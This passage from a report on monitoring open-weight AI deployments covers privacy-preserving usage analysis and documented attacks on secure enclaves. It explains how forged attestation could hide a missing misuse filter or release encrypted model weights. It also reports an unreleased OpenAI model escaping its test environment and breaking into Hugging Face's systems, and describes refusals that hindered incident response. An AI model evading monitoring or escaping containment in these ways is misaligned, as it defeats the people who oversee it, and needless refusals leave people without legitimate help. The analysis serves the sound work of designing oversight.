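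In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio is not differentially private. Tamkin and colleagues say its detailed written descriptions make a formal guarantee difficult, so they rely on several layers of protection and on testing. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that a local copy of Clio could leak private details from artificial medical chats, and that a differentially private system resisted the same attack better. Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the descriptions it planned to publish, but they failed.

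When Anthropic uses Clio to catch misuse, it removes some privacy protections by keeping small clusters, skipping the final privacy check and allowing a few authorised staff to trace results back to accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. They could not have done this with a differentially private total, because they needed to know which accounts were in the cluster.

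Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio, even without the usual thresholds, is not useful for finding rare events such as a single case of extreme misuse. It is better at showing where a classifier goes wrong. For example, it showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and with statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Aggregated reports from local deployers could also help developers find such errors and reduce false alarms.

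### Urania and the cost of a formal guarantee

Google researchers built Urania to produce summaries like Clio's with a formal privacy guarantee, and *SHIP* (2026) describes it as a differentially private version of Clio. Urania groups conversations using a noisy clustering method (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, *Urania*, 2025). A language model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another step writes each cluster's summary from the most common keywords alone, so an unusual name in one conversation can't end up in the summary.

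Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The total ε here is the sum of the amounts they allotted to clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list:

| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | no limit | 90.7% |
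| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters also fell, from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues could not determine which topics disappeared, but rare ones seem especially likely to be lost, and misuse may well be among them. The remaining summaries were no worse to read. A language model acting as judge preferred them to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, though it scored both kinds very low when it rated them separately.

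Even the "high privacy" setting gave each conversation much less protection than Recorder gives each upload. Google later obtained a far stronger guarantee with far more data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to sort 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini into about 800 clusters. Nobody looked at an individual image or prompt, and the total ε for all the published statistics was at most 0.04.

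The size of the collection helps, because noise that would obscure a cluster of 50 conversations hardly affects one of 5,000. Random sampling helps too, since nobody can be sure that a particular conversation was in the sample. But the guarantee covers one conversation, so the limit for someone with 100 conversations in the collection would be 4. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, so a small fraud operation would not have appeared in the results.

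### Who controlled the machines

None of these systems has collected misuse reports from organisations running open-weight models on their own servers. Clio runs on Anthropic's servers. The outside studies described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) used about 250,000 conversations each and left out business and API customers. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on public data, and Google then used it on conversations it already held.

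Recorder comes closest to monitoring a model on the deployer's own hardware, because its transcripts start on users' own phones. But Google wrote the app and runs the enclaves, and users have little reason to falsify a transcript. A deployer with its own server could alter or bypass the reporting software.

A first trial with willing deployers would probably also be small, and the noise added centrally does not shrink when fewer organisations take part. If 50 hospitals joined and two had a case of misuse, noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would make it hard to tell two cases from none.

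## What documented attacks on enclaves mean when the deployer owns the machine

Attested misuse filters and encrypted models both depend on an enclave that keeps out whoever runs the server. Chip makers sold server enclaves mainly to cloud customers, who rent a machine and don't want the cloud company to read their data. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA all promise their enclaves will keep data secret and unaltered even after an attacker has completely taken over the server's operating system.

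That promise assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that AMD's design treats the hypervisor, the software that manages a server's virtual machines, as hostile, but trusts whoever physically hosts the server not to attack the chip. In a cloud, the same company usually runs the hypervisor and hosts the server, so customers have to trust it not to attack the chip even though they don't have to trust its hypervisor.

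*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) considers this reasonable because a cloud company that attacked its own servers would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain. When a developer monitors a model on a hospital's server, the hospital takes the place of the cloud company. A deployer that wanted to escape monitoring would have no cloud customers to lose, and would gain an unmonitored model. It could also keep its own server open for a month, whereas a dishonest technician in a data centre has to work quickly and avoid being noticed.

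### Six attacks from 2025 and 2026

University researchers, some of them working with companies, found all six attacks below. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects part of a single program, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | What failed | Products affected | Physical access | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | An attacker could steal the key that signs attestation reports. | Intel SGX on older servers | Yes | Intel: out of scope |
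| Battering RAM (2025) | An attacker could read and alter protected memory. | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on older servers | Yes | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |
| TEE.fail (2025) | An attacker could extract secret keys from encrypted memory. | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |
| DDRop (2026) | The processor could not tell whether protected memory was up to date. | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes, briefly | Intel and AMD coordinated the disclosure with the researchers |
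| Mior (2026) | The processor started without all of its memory protections in place. | AMD SEV-SNP | No | AMD: firmware updates |
| Skyfall (2026) | Data from a protected virtual machine leaked to the hypervisor. | AMD SEV-SNP | No | AMD: microcode and firmware updates |

The first four attacks require someone to install a device inside the server, but the device is cheap. It costs less than $1,000 for WireTap, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and less than 50 euros for Battering RAM, according to KU Leuven, one of the universities behind it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of its device at $159, not counting research and assembly. A deployer would still need considerable skill to carry out these attacks.

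The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to alter protected memory on an up-to-date Intel TDX system instead of only reading it. De Meulemeester and colleagues made a virtual machine they controlled pass attestation as a trusted one. TDX's optional, stronger memory protection did not prevent the forgery.

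The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that both attacks require control of the hypervisor, and that Mior also requires control of the firmware that starts the server. A deployer normally controls the hypervisor and firmware on its own machine, and neither attack requires tampering with the server's memory or processor. Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts, though the researchers tested it on only one processor. They think AMD's two previous generations may also be vulnerable. The Skyfall team recovered a disk-encryption key from a protected virtual machine, but had first modified that machine's software to make the test easier.

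Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can silently redirect a connection from an attested server to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

### What a forged attestation could hide

A forged attestation can make a server without a misuse filter look like an approved one. In WireTap, the attacker steals the signing key, which "allows any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" (WireTap researchers, quoted by The Hacker News, 2025). With Mior and DDRop, the key stays secret, but the genuine chip signs a report with a false measurement. The signature is valid in either case, so the verifier can't tell the false report from a true one.

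The damage from a forged attestation depends on how the developer uses attestation. If the developer uses it only to confirm that a hospital's filter is running, it might receive reports of few or no alarms after a forgery, much as it would from a well-behaved hospital. If it discovered the forgery a year later, that year's reports would be worthless, but it could stop relying on that server.

The loss can be permanent if the attestation also releases a key to encrypted weights. A deployer with a forged report could obtain the key, decrypt and copy the weights, and run the model on any number of unmonitored machines. Attacks that expose an enclave's memory could also give the deployer the weights, without a forged report. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights.

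A developer that sends the same model to many customers is exposed to the least trustworthy of them. Suppose each customer has a 0.1% chance per year of extracting the weights and publishing them, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 2% with 20 customers and about 63% with 1,000. Encrypting each customer's copy with a different key would not help, because the model inside is the same.

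Forged attestations could also harm deployers. In some of the differential privacy schemes, a hospital sends its true answers to an enclave that the developer may own. A developer that owns the enclave has physical access to it, and could use a forged report to trick the hospital into sending its answers to software that keeps them. Running the enclave in a large commercial cloud would reduce the risk, since the cloud company has little interest in the answers.

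### Why a sound GPU can still give a misleading result

A flaw in the main processor can undermine the attestation of a GPU that has no flaw. The GPU's report covers only the GPU, so the verifier depends on the main processor's report to know which software is using the GPU and whether that software is running inside a confidential virtual machine.

SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying their attack "also breaks GPU attestation", because NVIDIA's system relies on the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. Intel's combined check of the processor and GPU, described earlier, would have the same weakness. NVIDIA could correctly confirm that the GPU was genuine while a forged processor report hid that the GPU was running a model without a filter.

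### Patches

AMD could respond to Mior and Skyfall with software updates because neither attack depends on altering the processor or its memory. The Hacker News reports that AMD's first fixes are dated 12 August 2026, three months before the attacks became public. AMD planned to send server makers more firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Customers have to get these updates from their server's manufacturer, so a hospital might wait weeks or longer.

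A developer can refuse to release keys to servers with old firmware, which would also make careless deployers install updates. Until an update reaches customers, the developer must either refuse every customer with an affected chip or accept that a dishonest one might exploit the flaw. Refusing them could leave a hospital without a model it needs for daily work because its server maker was late with the update.

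No update can recover weights that someone has already copied. Delayed updates therefore do more harm to encrypted models than to misuse filters, which can produce reliable reports again once the server is secure.

### Revoking a key

The usual remedy for a stolen attestation key is for the chip maker to revoke its certificate, so that verifiers reject any report signed with the key. But someone has to notice the theft first. A cloud company that found a stolen key would have a reason to report it, but a deployer that had extracted the key from its own server would not. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, adds that even after someone reports a compromised machine, the chip maker may take time to revoke it.

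Revocation works poorly against Mior and DDRop, because no key has leaked. The developer could stop accepting a particular chip if it knew that the owner had forged a report. Otherwise it would have to reject every chip with the same flaw, including those of honest deployers.

A firmware update can give a chip a new signing key, but this might not help if the attacker has the permanent secret from which the chip derives its keys. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who extracted this secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips by combining several firmware flaws. A developer would probably have to stop trusting a chip whose permanent secret had leaked, and the deployer would have to replace it.

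### Seals and inspections

Physical protection could make some hardware attacks riskier for the deployer. A tamper-evident seal can show that someone has opened a server, and an inspector can look for added devices, but neither prevents the owner from opening the server.

Inspections alone would probably miss much of this tampering. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their device takes minutes to install, and KU Leuven says an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. If an inspector came every three months, the deployer could remove the device before each visit. Unannounced visits would be harder to evade, but a hospital or bank might not allow them. A seal would show that someone had opened the server between visits, provided the deployer could not forge a replacement.

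Repairing a sealed server also breaks its seal. Suppose a developer's customers have 1,000 sealed servers and 5% of them need a new internal part each year. The developer would have to investigate 50 broken seals a year, nearly all from legitimate repairs, or send someone to watch each repair. A broken seal would not show whether the deployer had extracted anything. The developer could withhold the next key, but that would not protect weights that had already leaked.

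A seal also provides no evidence of what happened before it was attached. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's user forum, Elod points out that an attacker could steal a processor's key months or years before installation, for example from a second-hand chip, and use it later. Sakurai suggests that organisations installing a machine could reset the information an attacker might use for forgeries, which Intel supports for SGX. A neutral inspector could perform the reset and seal the server immediately afterwards. This would deal with keys stolen earlier, but the server would then spend years in the deployer's building.

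### Proving who owns the server

Several proposals are designed to prove that a server belongs to an organisation that guards it well. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. The verifier checks that the identifier in this statement matches the one in the attestation report. Intel's software makes the statement valid for five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to withdraw it sooner.

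Sakurai's TEE Anchor also covers AMD and Arm chips. The organisation signs a certificate for each chip and can revoke it without waiting for the chip maker. In tests on Intel systems, the extra check took about five milliseconds, which would be too short a delay to justify leaving it out. Rezabek and colleagues instead link the virtual machine's attestation to a separate security chip certified by the cloud provider.

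All three would make it harder for an attacker to pass off a server at home as one in a guarded data centre, but they would not help when the suspect is the owner. A certificate could correctly identify a server as the hospital's without showing whether the hospital had tampered with it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who have physical access to the organisation's own machines.

Ownership certificates would be more useful if the hospital kept its server in a locked room at an independent data centre and the data centre's operator signed the certificate. The hospital would still have dedicated hardware, but the operator would control physical access. Deployers that must keep the model in their own building could not use this arrangement.

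The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group that keeps a shared register of chips and their locations, comes closer to an inspection system. According to Sakurai, registering a machine involves measures such as having members witness the process in person and attaching tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each machine. Sakurai considers these measures costly. They might suit a few dozen servers running a very dangerous model, but probably not every hospital with a local AI assistant.

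### The vendors' threat models

Chip makers say their enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research "does not change" its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it has no plans for a fix, for the same reason. It gave the same answer to the Battering RAM attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks.

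AMD's exclusions go beyond hardware tampering. Researchers built a tool called TDXRay that lets the host track which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD says the techniques are already known and outside the scope of its own design. A deployer would not have to open its server to study a protected model this way.

Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is defensible for cloud computing, because a cloud company can guard its buildings and protecting a chip from someone with laboratory equipment is expensive. Asad and colleagues argue that the recent attacks confirm that AMD was right to exclude them. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, and that data-centre staff, suppliers or a government might gain access to the hardware.

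Both sides are discussing data centres, where the question is how likely an attacker is to get physical access. When a developer monitors an on-premises server, the deployer it wants to monitor has physical access from the first day, so the developer can't exclude physical attacks from its threat model just because the chip maker has.

Mior differs because AMD's design already treats the hypervisor and the start-up firmware as untrusted. The researchers say their attack therefore stays within AMD's threat model. This distinction is why AMD issued updates for Mior and Skyfall but planned none for Battering RAM or TEE.fail.

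### Numerous flaws, and how many are fixable

One can argue that enclaves have many flaws because, like many other products, they are complex, and that researchers and vendors are steadily fixing those flaws. Trail of Bits took a similar view of the problems it found in WhatsApp's system. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes attacks on Intel or AMD enclaves in 2023, 2024 and 2025, yet companies kept adopting the technology.

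AMD's record partly supports this argument. BadRAM, an attack disclosed in 2024, needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. AMD later added a check at start-up and included the result in its attestation reports. It also introduced ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted contents of a protected virtual machine's memory.

But later attacks have got past both defences. Battering RAM worked despite the fixes for BadRAM, and TEE.fail extracted keys from AMD systems that had ciphertext hiding, as The Hacker News (2025) reports. Mior also worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. It was at least the third attack in about a year, after RMPocalypse and Fabricked, to corrupt the table that AMD's chips use to record who owns each part of memory. Mior reports that its flaw is unrelated to Fabricked and the fix for it.

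The physical attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. Identical data stored in the same place looks the same after encryption, and the processor does not check that what it reads is the latest version. According to Sakurai, Intel's SGX for consumer computers used encryption that varied with every write and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it reduced performance. Servers have far more memory to protect, so a similar defence could slow them down more.

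Engineers therefore know at least part of the solution, but it requires new processors, which might be slower. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is adding tamper protection to some chips, but these appear to be its programmable Versal chips, not the EPYC processors used in servers.

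The software flaws are numerous but fixable. A developer could require current firmware and accept some remaining risk, as companies do with operating systems. Vulnerabilities to physical attacks are harder to fix on servers already in use, because updates can't replace the servers' memory encryption.

The flaws matter less for some deployers. A hospital that wants monitoring has no reason to attack its own server, and a patched enclave can still protect the filter from an employee or intruder with only network access to the machine. A fraudster who can download a suitable open-weight model has no need to attack an enclave. The flaws matter most when a deployer wants a model it can get only in encrypted form, or when a regulator requires attestation from deployers who would prefer to avoid it.

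### Intel's move from SGX to TDX

In October 2026 Intel announced that it would phase out SGX and concentrate on TDX. The upcoming Diamond Rapids processors will be the last to support SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and plans to add features to TDX, including protected connections to other devices and encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

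SGX, the product that WireTap attacked, will eventually be discontinued, but TEE.fail and DDRop also affect TDX. Moving to TDX changes how much software the enclave contains, but the owner still has physical access to the hardware. A deployer could also choose AMD, but its SEV-SNP is vulnerable to five of the six attacks in the table.

TDX also currently depends on SGX. Rezabek and colleagues explain that two Intel-supplied SGX enclaves help produce the signed evidence for a TDX virtual machine. An attacker who extracts keys from those enclaves can therefore forge TDX reports, even if the deployer never uses SGX for anything else. Intel will need another way to sign TDX reports on processors without SGX.

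TDX also has software flaws. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel disclosed critical ones in November 2026, among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD announced together. Some of these vulnerabilities still had no fix. Because older SGX machines will remain in service into the 2030s, developers will have to decide for years which generations of hardware to accept.

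## Deployers' privacy objections and the answers to them

Even if enclaves had no flaws, many deployers would not want software on their servers that reports to an outsider. Some chose an open-weight model to avoid that.

### Data that has to stay on site

Many organisations run models locally because a law or contract restricts where their data can go. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the Turkish bank Akbank runs Claude in a private data centre partly to comply with local rules on data location. Other companies worry about trade secrets. *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, from Tom's Hardware, reports growing "paranoia" about customers' intellectual property. NVIDIA, which sells much of the hardware for confidential computing, uses OpenAI's coding tool Codex under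 a zero-data-retention policy.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't generally require a hospital to keep records in its own building. But a hospital that sent flagged prompts about patients to a developer would need a legal basis for sharing the data, and could share only what the purpose required. It would also have to meet extra conditions for health data and follow the restrictions on any transfer outside the EU. The developer would be using the text for its own safety programme, so it probably couldn't claim to be processing the data only on the hospital's instructions.

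The simplest answer is for deployers to keep the text on site and send out only a monthly count of alarms. The count would not identify anyone, so data-protection law would seldom prevent deployers from sharing it. But an alarm record that included an employee's login and the time of the request would be personal data, even without the prompt.

Other parties may still be able to use data that is kept on site. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes how Google monitors customers of its hosted models. For one new category, Google stores the logs inside the customer's own cloud environment for up to 30 days, and its staff may not read them if the customer has a master agreement. Google can still analyse the logs automatically, and the customer's own encryption keys don't cover them. A hospital that agreed to monitoring on its own server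 should therefore ask which programs can read the logs, as well as where they are stored.

### Networks with no outside connection

An air-gapped network has no connection to any outside network, so monitoring software on it can't report automatically. Staff could copy the alarm counts to a disk each month and send it to the developer, who would then learn about misuse up to a month late. That delay might be acceptable for a bank's internal assistant but would be too long to stop a fraud campaign.

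Some isolated sites could send reports out through a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. A power station, for example, can use one to publish its readings without giving attackers a way in. But a network that holds military secrets needs to let data in and not out, so someone would have to approve taking even a single number out on a disk.

Alternatively, the developer's own employees can inspect alarms inside the deployer's network if they have the necessary security clearance. This is expensive, and few hospitals or banks would want a supplier's staff in the building, but it lets the developer investigate without removing any text from the network.

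### What vendors of closed models do at isolated sites

Google has offered its Gemini models for air-gapped data centres since August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google can't receive logs from such a site as it does in its own cloud, so any remaining safeguards have to work locally.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over whether the company could restrict military uses of Claude. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court it has no visibility into its models and no way to shut them down once the Pentagon has deployed them. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a declaration by Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, that the company can't see the prompts military users enter. Anthropic can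 update the model only if the government and its cloud provider approve.

Anthropic offered this as reassurance because the Pentagon feared interference. It also means Anthropic can't check whether the Pentagon is keeping to the company's ban on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It has to rely on its contract, the model's refusals and whatever the Pentagon tells it.

OpenAI took a different approach with the same customer. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that OpenAI's models for classified work run only in the cloud, where the company runs and updates its own classifiers and keeps full discretion over its safeguards. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also involved. The agreement excludes edge devices, meaning hardware in the field such as drones. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on such a device,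 and that the cloud arrangement lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits.

This is a clear case of a vendor refusing one kind of local deployment so that it could keep its safeguards. It also shows that a developer can monitor use on a network isolated from the public internet, provided the developer runs the service inside that network and the customer admits its staff. It is less certain how much OpenAI's classifiers could detect, because a request to summarise a set of phone records may look the same whether or not the surveillance behind it is lawful.

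Powerful customers also bargain over the safeguards. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Biddle obtained a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

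OpenAI's refusal has exceptions. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are becoming available in customers' own data centres through AWS AI Factories, a service from Amazon's cloud division. The customer supplies the site, power and network connection, and AWS runs the machines. OpenAI has also published open-weight models, called gpt-oss, which anyone can run without OpenAI's classifiers.

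Wheatley reports that neither AWS nor Anthropic can see what customers do with Claude in an AI Factory, and that the models on offer include Claude Fable in some regions. Google Cloud, by contrast, tells customers they must share their prompts and responses with Anthropic to use Fable 5. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards might reconcile these two arrangements if the automated checks could run on site, but Anthropic would then depend on the customer to act on the alarms.

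### What usage totals can reveal

Deployers may object even to a bare count of requests. Suppose a law firm normally sends its model 20,000 requests a week, and the number rises to 60,000 a week in the three weeks before a client announces a merger. Anyone who saw the weekly figures would know that something large was under way. A developer could also use the figures commercially, for instance to raise the price for a customer that depends on its model.

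Less detailed reports would reveal much less. The firm could state once a quarter whether it had sent fewer than 100,000 requests, between 100,000 and a million, or more than a million. A normal quarter of 13 weeks has 260,000 requests and the merger quarter has 380,000, so both fall in the middle band. A year of reports would have only 81 possible sequences of answers. But the middle band would also hide a fraud operation that sent 100,000 requests. Differential privacy has the same drawback when it protects a single firm's figure.

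Gloria Z warns that traffic volume and timing can identify users or leak other sensitive information even when the content is private. If software sent a message whenever a classifier raised an alarm, an observer on the network could count the alarms without decrypting anything. Sending reports of a fixed size on a fixed schedule would prevent this. She also notes that a chip's performance counters, which could help an inspector check declared usage, have leaked secrets from enclaves.

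Deployers are likely to worry more about reporting alarm counts than usage totals. A hospital that reported 40 alarms might have to explain them to a regulator, an insurer or a journalist, even if all 40 were false.

### Legitimate work that looks like misuse

Security teams read malicious code and study attacks, so their requests often resemble an attacker's. In *The safety penalty*, an essay for Cisco's threat-intelligence group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that AI companies' safeguards increasingly hinder these teams. The penalty is the time an analyst loses when a model refuses to unscramble a piece of malware or explain a working exploit.

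Bianco's main example is an incident from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, and the switch delayed its response to the break-in. Bianco points out that most organisations couldn't have made that switch at short notice.

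Attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. Bianco says that state-sponsored groups moved their work to models they hosted themselves after AI companies banned them. The essay concludes that security teams need "operational sovereignty", meaning the final say over what their AI may do. It recommends that they measure how often their model refuses, and either keep a fallback ready or use a model that won't refuse. Tse and colleagues make a related case that open weights let defenders adapt models and run them on their own infrastructure for incident response, without depending on a few closed providers.

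This is an argument against refusals, which monitoring doesn't require. Software that only counts alarms would have let Hugging Face's investigation continue. Hosted services already offer fewer refusals in exchange for more monitoring, to some extent. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals, and Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses when customers use certain Claude models under this program. Some defenders might accept logging to avoid refusals, though logs of an incident can contain a victim's data.

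But part of Bianco's argument does apply to monitoring. Attackers wouldn't install the monitoring software, so only defenders would have to deal with the false alarms, and there could be many. Suppose a security team sends 500 requests a day and a classifier flags 40% of them. It would raise an average of 200 alarms a day, with a standard deviation of about 11 if the requests are independent. That variation would hide a dishonest analyst whose requests added five alarms, though not an intruder whose requests added 50.

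Even the visible surge would be hard to interpret. If the team doubled its requests while responding to a real attack, it would trigger about 400 alarms. A developer that reacted by withholding the next decryption key could leave the team without its model during the emergency. Hospitals have a milder version of this problem, since a poisons specialist may ask about lethal doses every day.

The deployer's own staff could review the flags, and the developer could agree in advance to ask about a high count before refusing anything. The developer could also compare each deployer with its own past figures, so that a security company isn't judged by the standards of an accounting firm. Like internal review in general, these measures depend on the deployer's management being honest.

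### Attesting to a policy without reading the conversations

Deployers also fear that a channel built for one purpose will later be used for another. A reporting tool for biological weapons could be extended to detect copyright infringement, union organising or criticism of a government.

The strongest reply is that a server can use attestation to prove it follows a monitoring policy without showing anyone the conversations. Gloria Z thinks the choice between privacy and verification may be a false one, and she considers the loss of personal privacy one of the worst ways AI governance could fail. She also points out that the same method could constrain the powerful, since an outside auditor could use it to verify that a government was not using AI for surveillance.

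If the enclave stays secure, this reply addresses the fear that someone at the developer will read the chats. But it still relies on people the deployer may not trust to do three jobs.

Someone has to choose what the filter detects, and a filter for political dissent can pass attestation just as one for nerve-agent recipes can. If the software's developer publishes every approved version in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, deployers can at least see that the filter has changed. They may still have to accept the change if they can't get the next decryption key without it.

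Somebody also has to inspect the code. A misuse classifier is usually a trained model, so an auditor couldn't tell what it flags by reading its weights or the surrounding program, and would have to test it with examples. Publishing the tests would let every deployer repeat them, but it would also help attackers find wording the classifier misses. Gloria Z leaves open whether companies can keep their weights and other proprietary parts private without undermining such audits.

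Finally, whoever receives the flags may have to hand them over. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it had promised to delete, as possible evidence in a copyright case that The New York Times had brought. The safest protection against later demands is to collect less, because a developer that received only monthly counts would have little to hand over.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

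The closest precedent is client-side scanning, in which software on a person's device examines content before the device encrypts or sends it. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against a list of known child sexual abuse images.

The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo that stayed the same if someone resized or slightly altered the picture. It would compare this with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images and attach an encrypted record of the result to the photo. Apple could decrypt the records of matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then review the matches and, if they were abuse images, report the account to the US clearing house for such material.

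Apple tried to address in advance the fear that its photo scanning would be widened. A fingerprint would go on the list only if child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied it, and Apple would publish a hash of the whole list so that people could check that every phone had the same one. Like the attestation proposal, Apple's plan in effect offered a verifiable policy without exposing anyone's ordinary photos.

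Many security researchers were not persuaded. Within weeks, some had extracted the fingerprinting software from Apple's operating system and produced unrelated images with matching fingerprints. In October 2021 fourteen prominent computer scientists published *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues), which set out the case against client-side scanning in general. These are its main objections:

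- Scanning on the device gives outsiders potential access to everything a person stores there, including things the person never shares.
- Only policy limits the search to one kind of content. Governments can demand additions, and users can't tell what a list of fingerprints represents.
- Criminals can study the scanner on their own phones and learn to evade it, or make innocent images that trigger it.
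- The scanner adds a new target for hackers, hostile states and people close to the user, such as an abusive partner.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023, it told a child-safety group that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance, an argument close to the one its critics had made.

In the European Union, the debate has moved away from compulsory scanning of messages. The European Commission proposed a law in May 2022 that would have let authorities order messaging services to look for child abuse material, including in encrypted messages. The European Parliament's position of November 2023 limited such orders to specific suspects or groups and excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. The member states disagreed for three years. In November 2025 they agreed on a position that would let companies continue to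 scan voluntarily but had no compulsory detection orders. This allowed negotiations with Parliament on a final text to begin.

### How far the comparison with phones goes

The comparison is strongest for individuals, who may use an open-weight model on a laptop to draft private letters or ask about an illness. A compulsory classifier on that laptop would raise nearly every objection in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. Employees of a monitored hospital are in a similar position to phone owners, because their employer accepts the software for them.

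The comparison with phone scanning is weaker for the hospital itself, which controls its own machine in a way an iPhone's owner does not. The hospital can negotiate a contract, hire an auditor, restrict what leaves its network and refuse the software. It may also want the classifier's alarms. The classifier would examine what people send to one model, while a phone scanner runs on a device that holds years of messages and photos.

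False alarms make misuse monitoring harder to defend than Apple's plan. Apple was looking for copies of known images and assumed that its software would wrongly match one photo in a million. A person with 100,000 photos could expect 0.1 false matches, so the threshold of 30 matches gave strong protection against accidents. A misuse classifier has to judge new text, and the hospital in the earlier example, with about ten false alarms a day, would reach the same threshold in about three days. Raising the threshold would protect the hospital's staff but let a small amount of serious misuse go unnoticed.

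### Leverage for foreign vendors and states

A deployer may trust the current monitoring policy and still not want a foreign company to have any power over its systems. An American bank that runs a Chinese model would probably not send alarms to the model's developer, and a Chinese bank would have the same reservations about an American developer. Sending the alarms to an independent recipient in the deployer's own country would partly answer this objection, but the developer would then see only what that recipient passed on.

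Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that in 2025 American policymakers were considering requirements to track chips, while Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA's executives over possible tracking functions in its H20 chip. NVIDIA responded in English and Chinese with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says its GPUs contain none of these and never should.

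A kill switch lets someone else disable a device remotely. NVIDIA argues that hackers would eventually find any such switch, and that the damage could spread widely because its GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and cars as well as AI servers. The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

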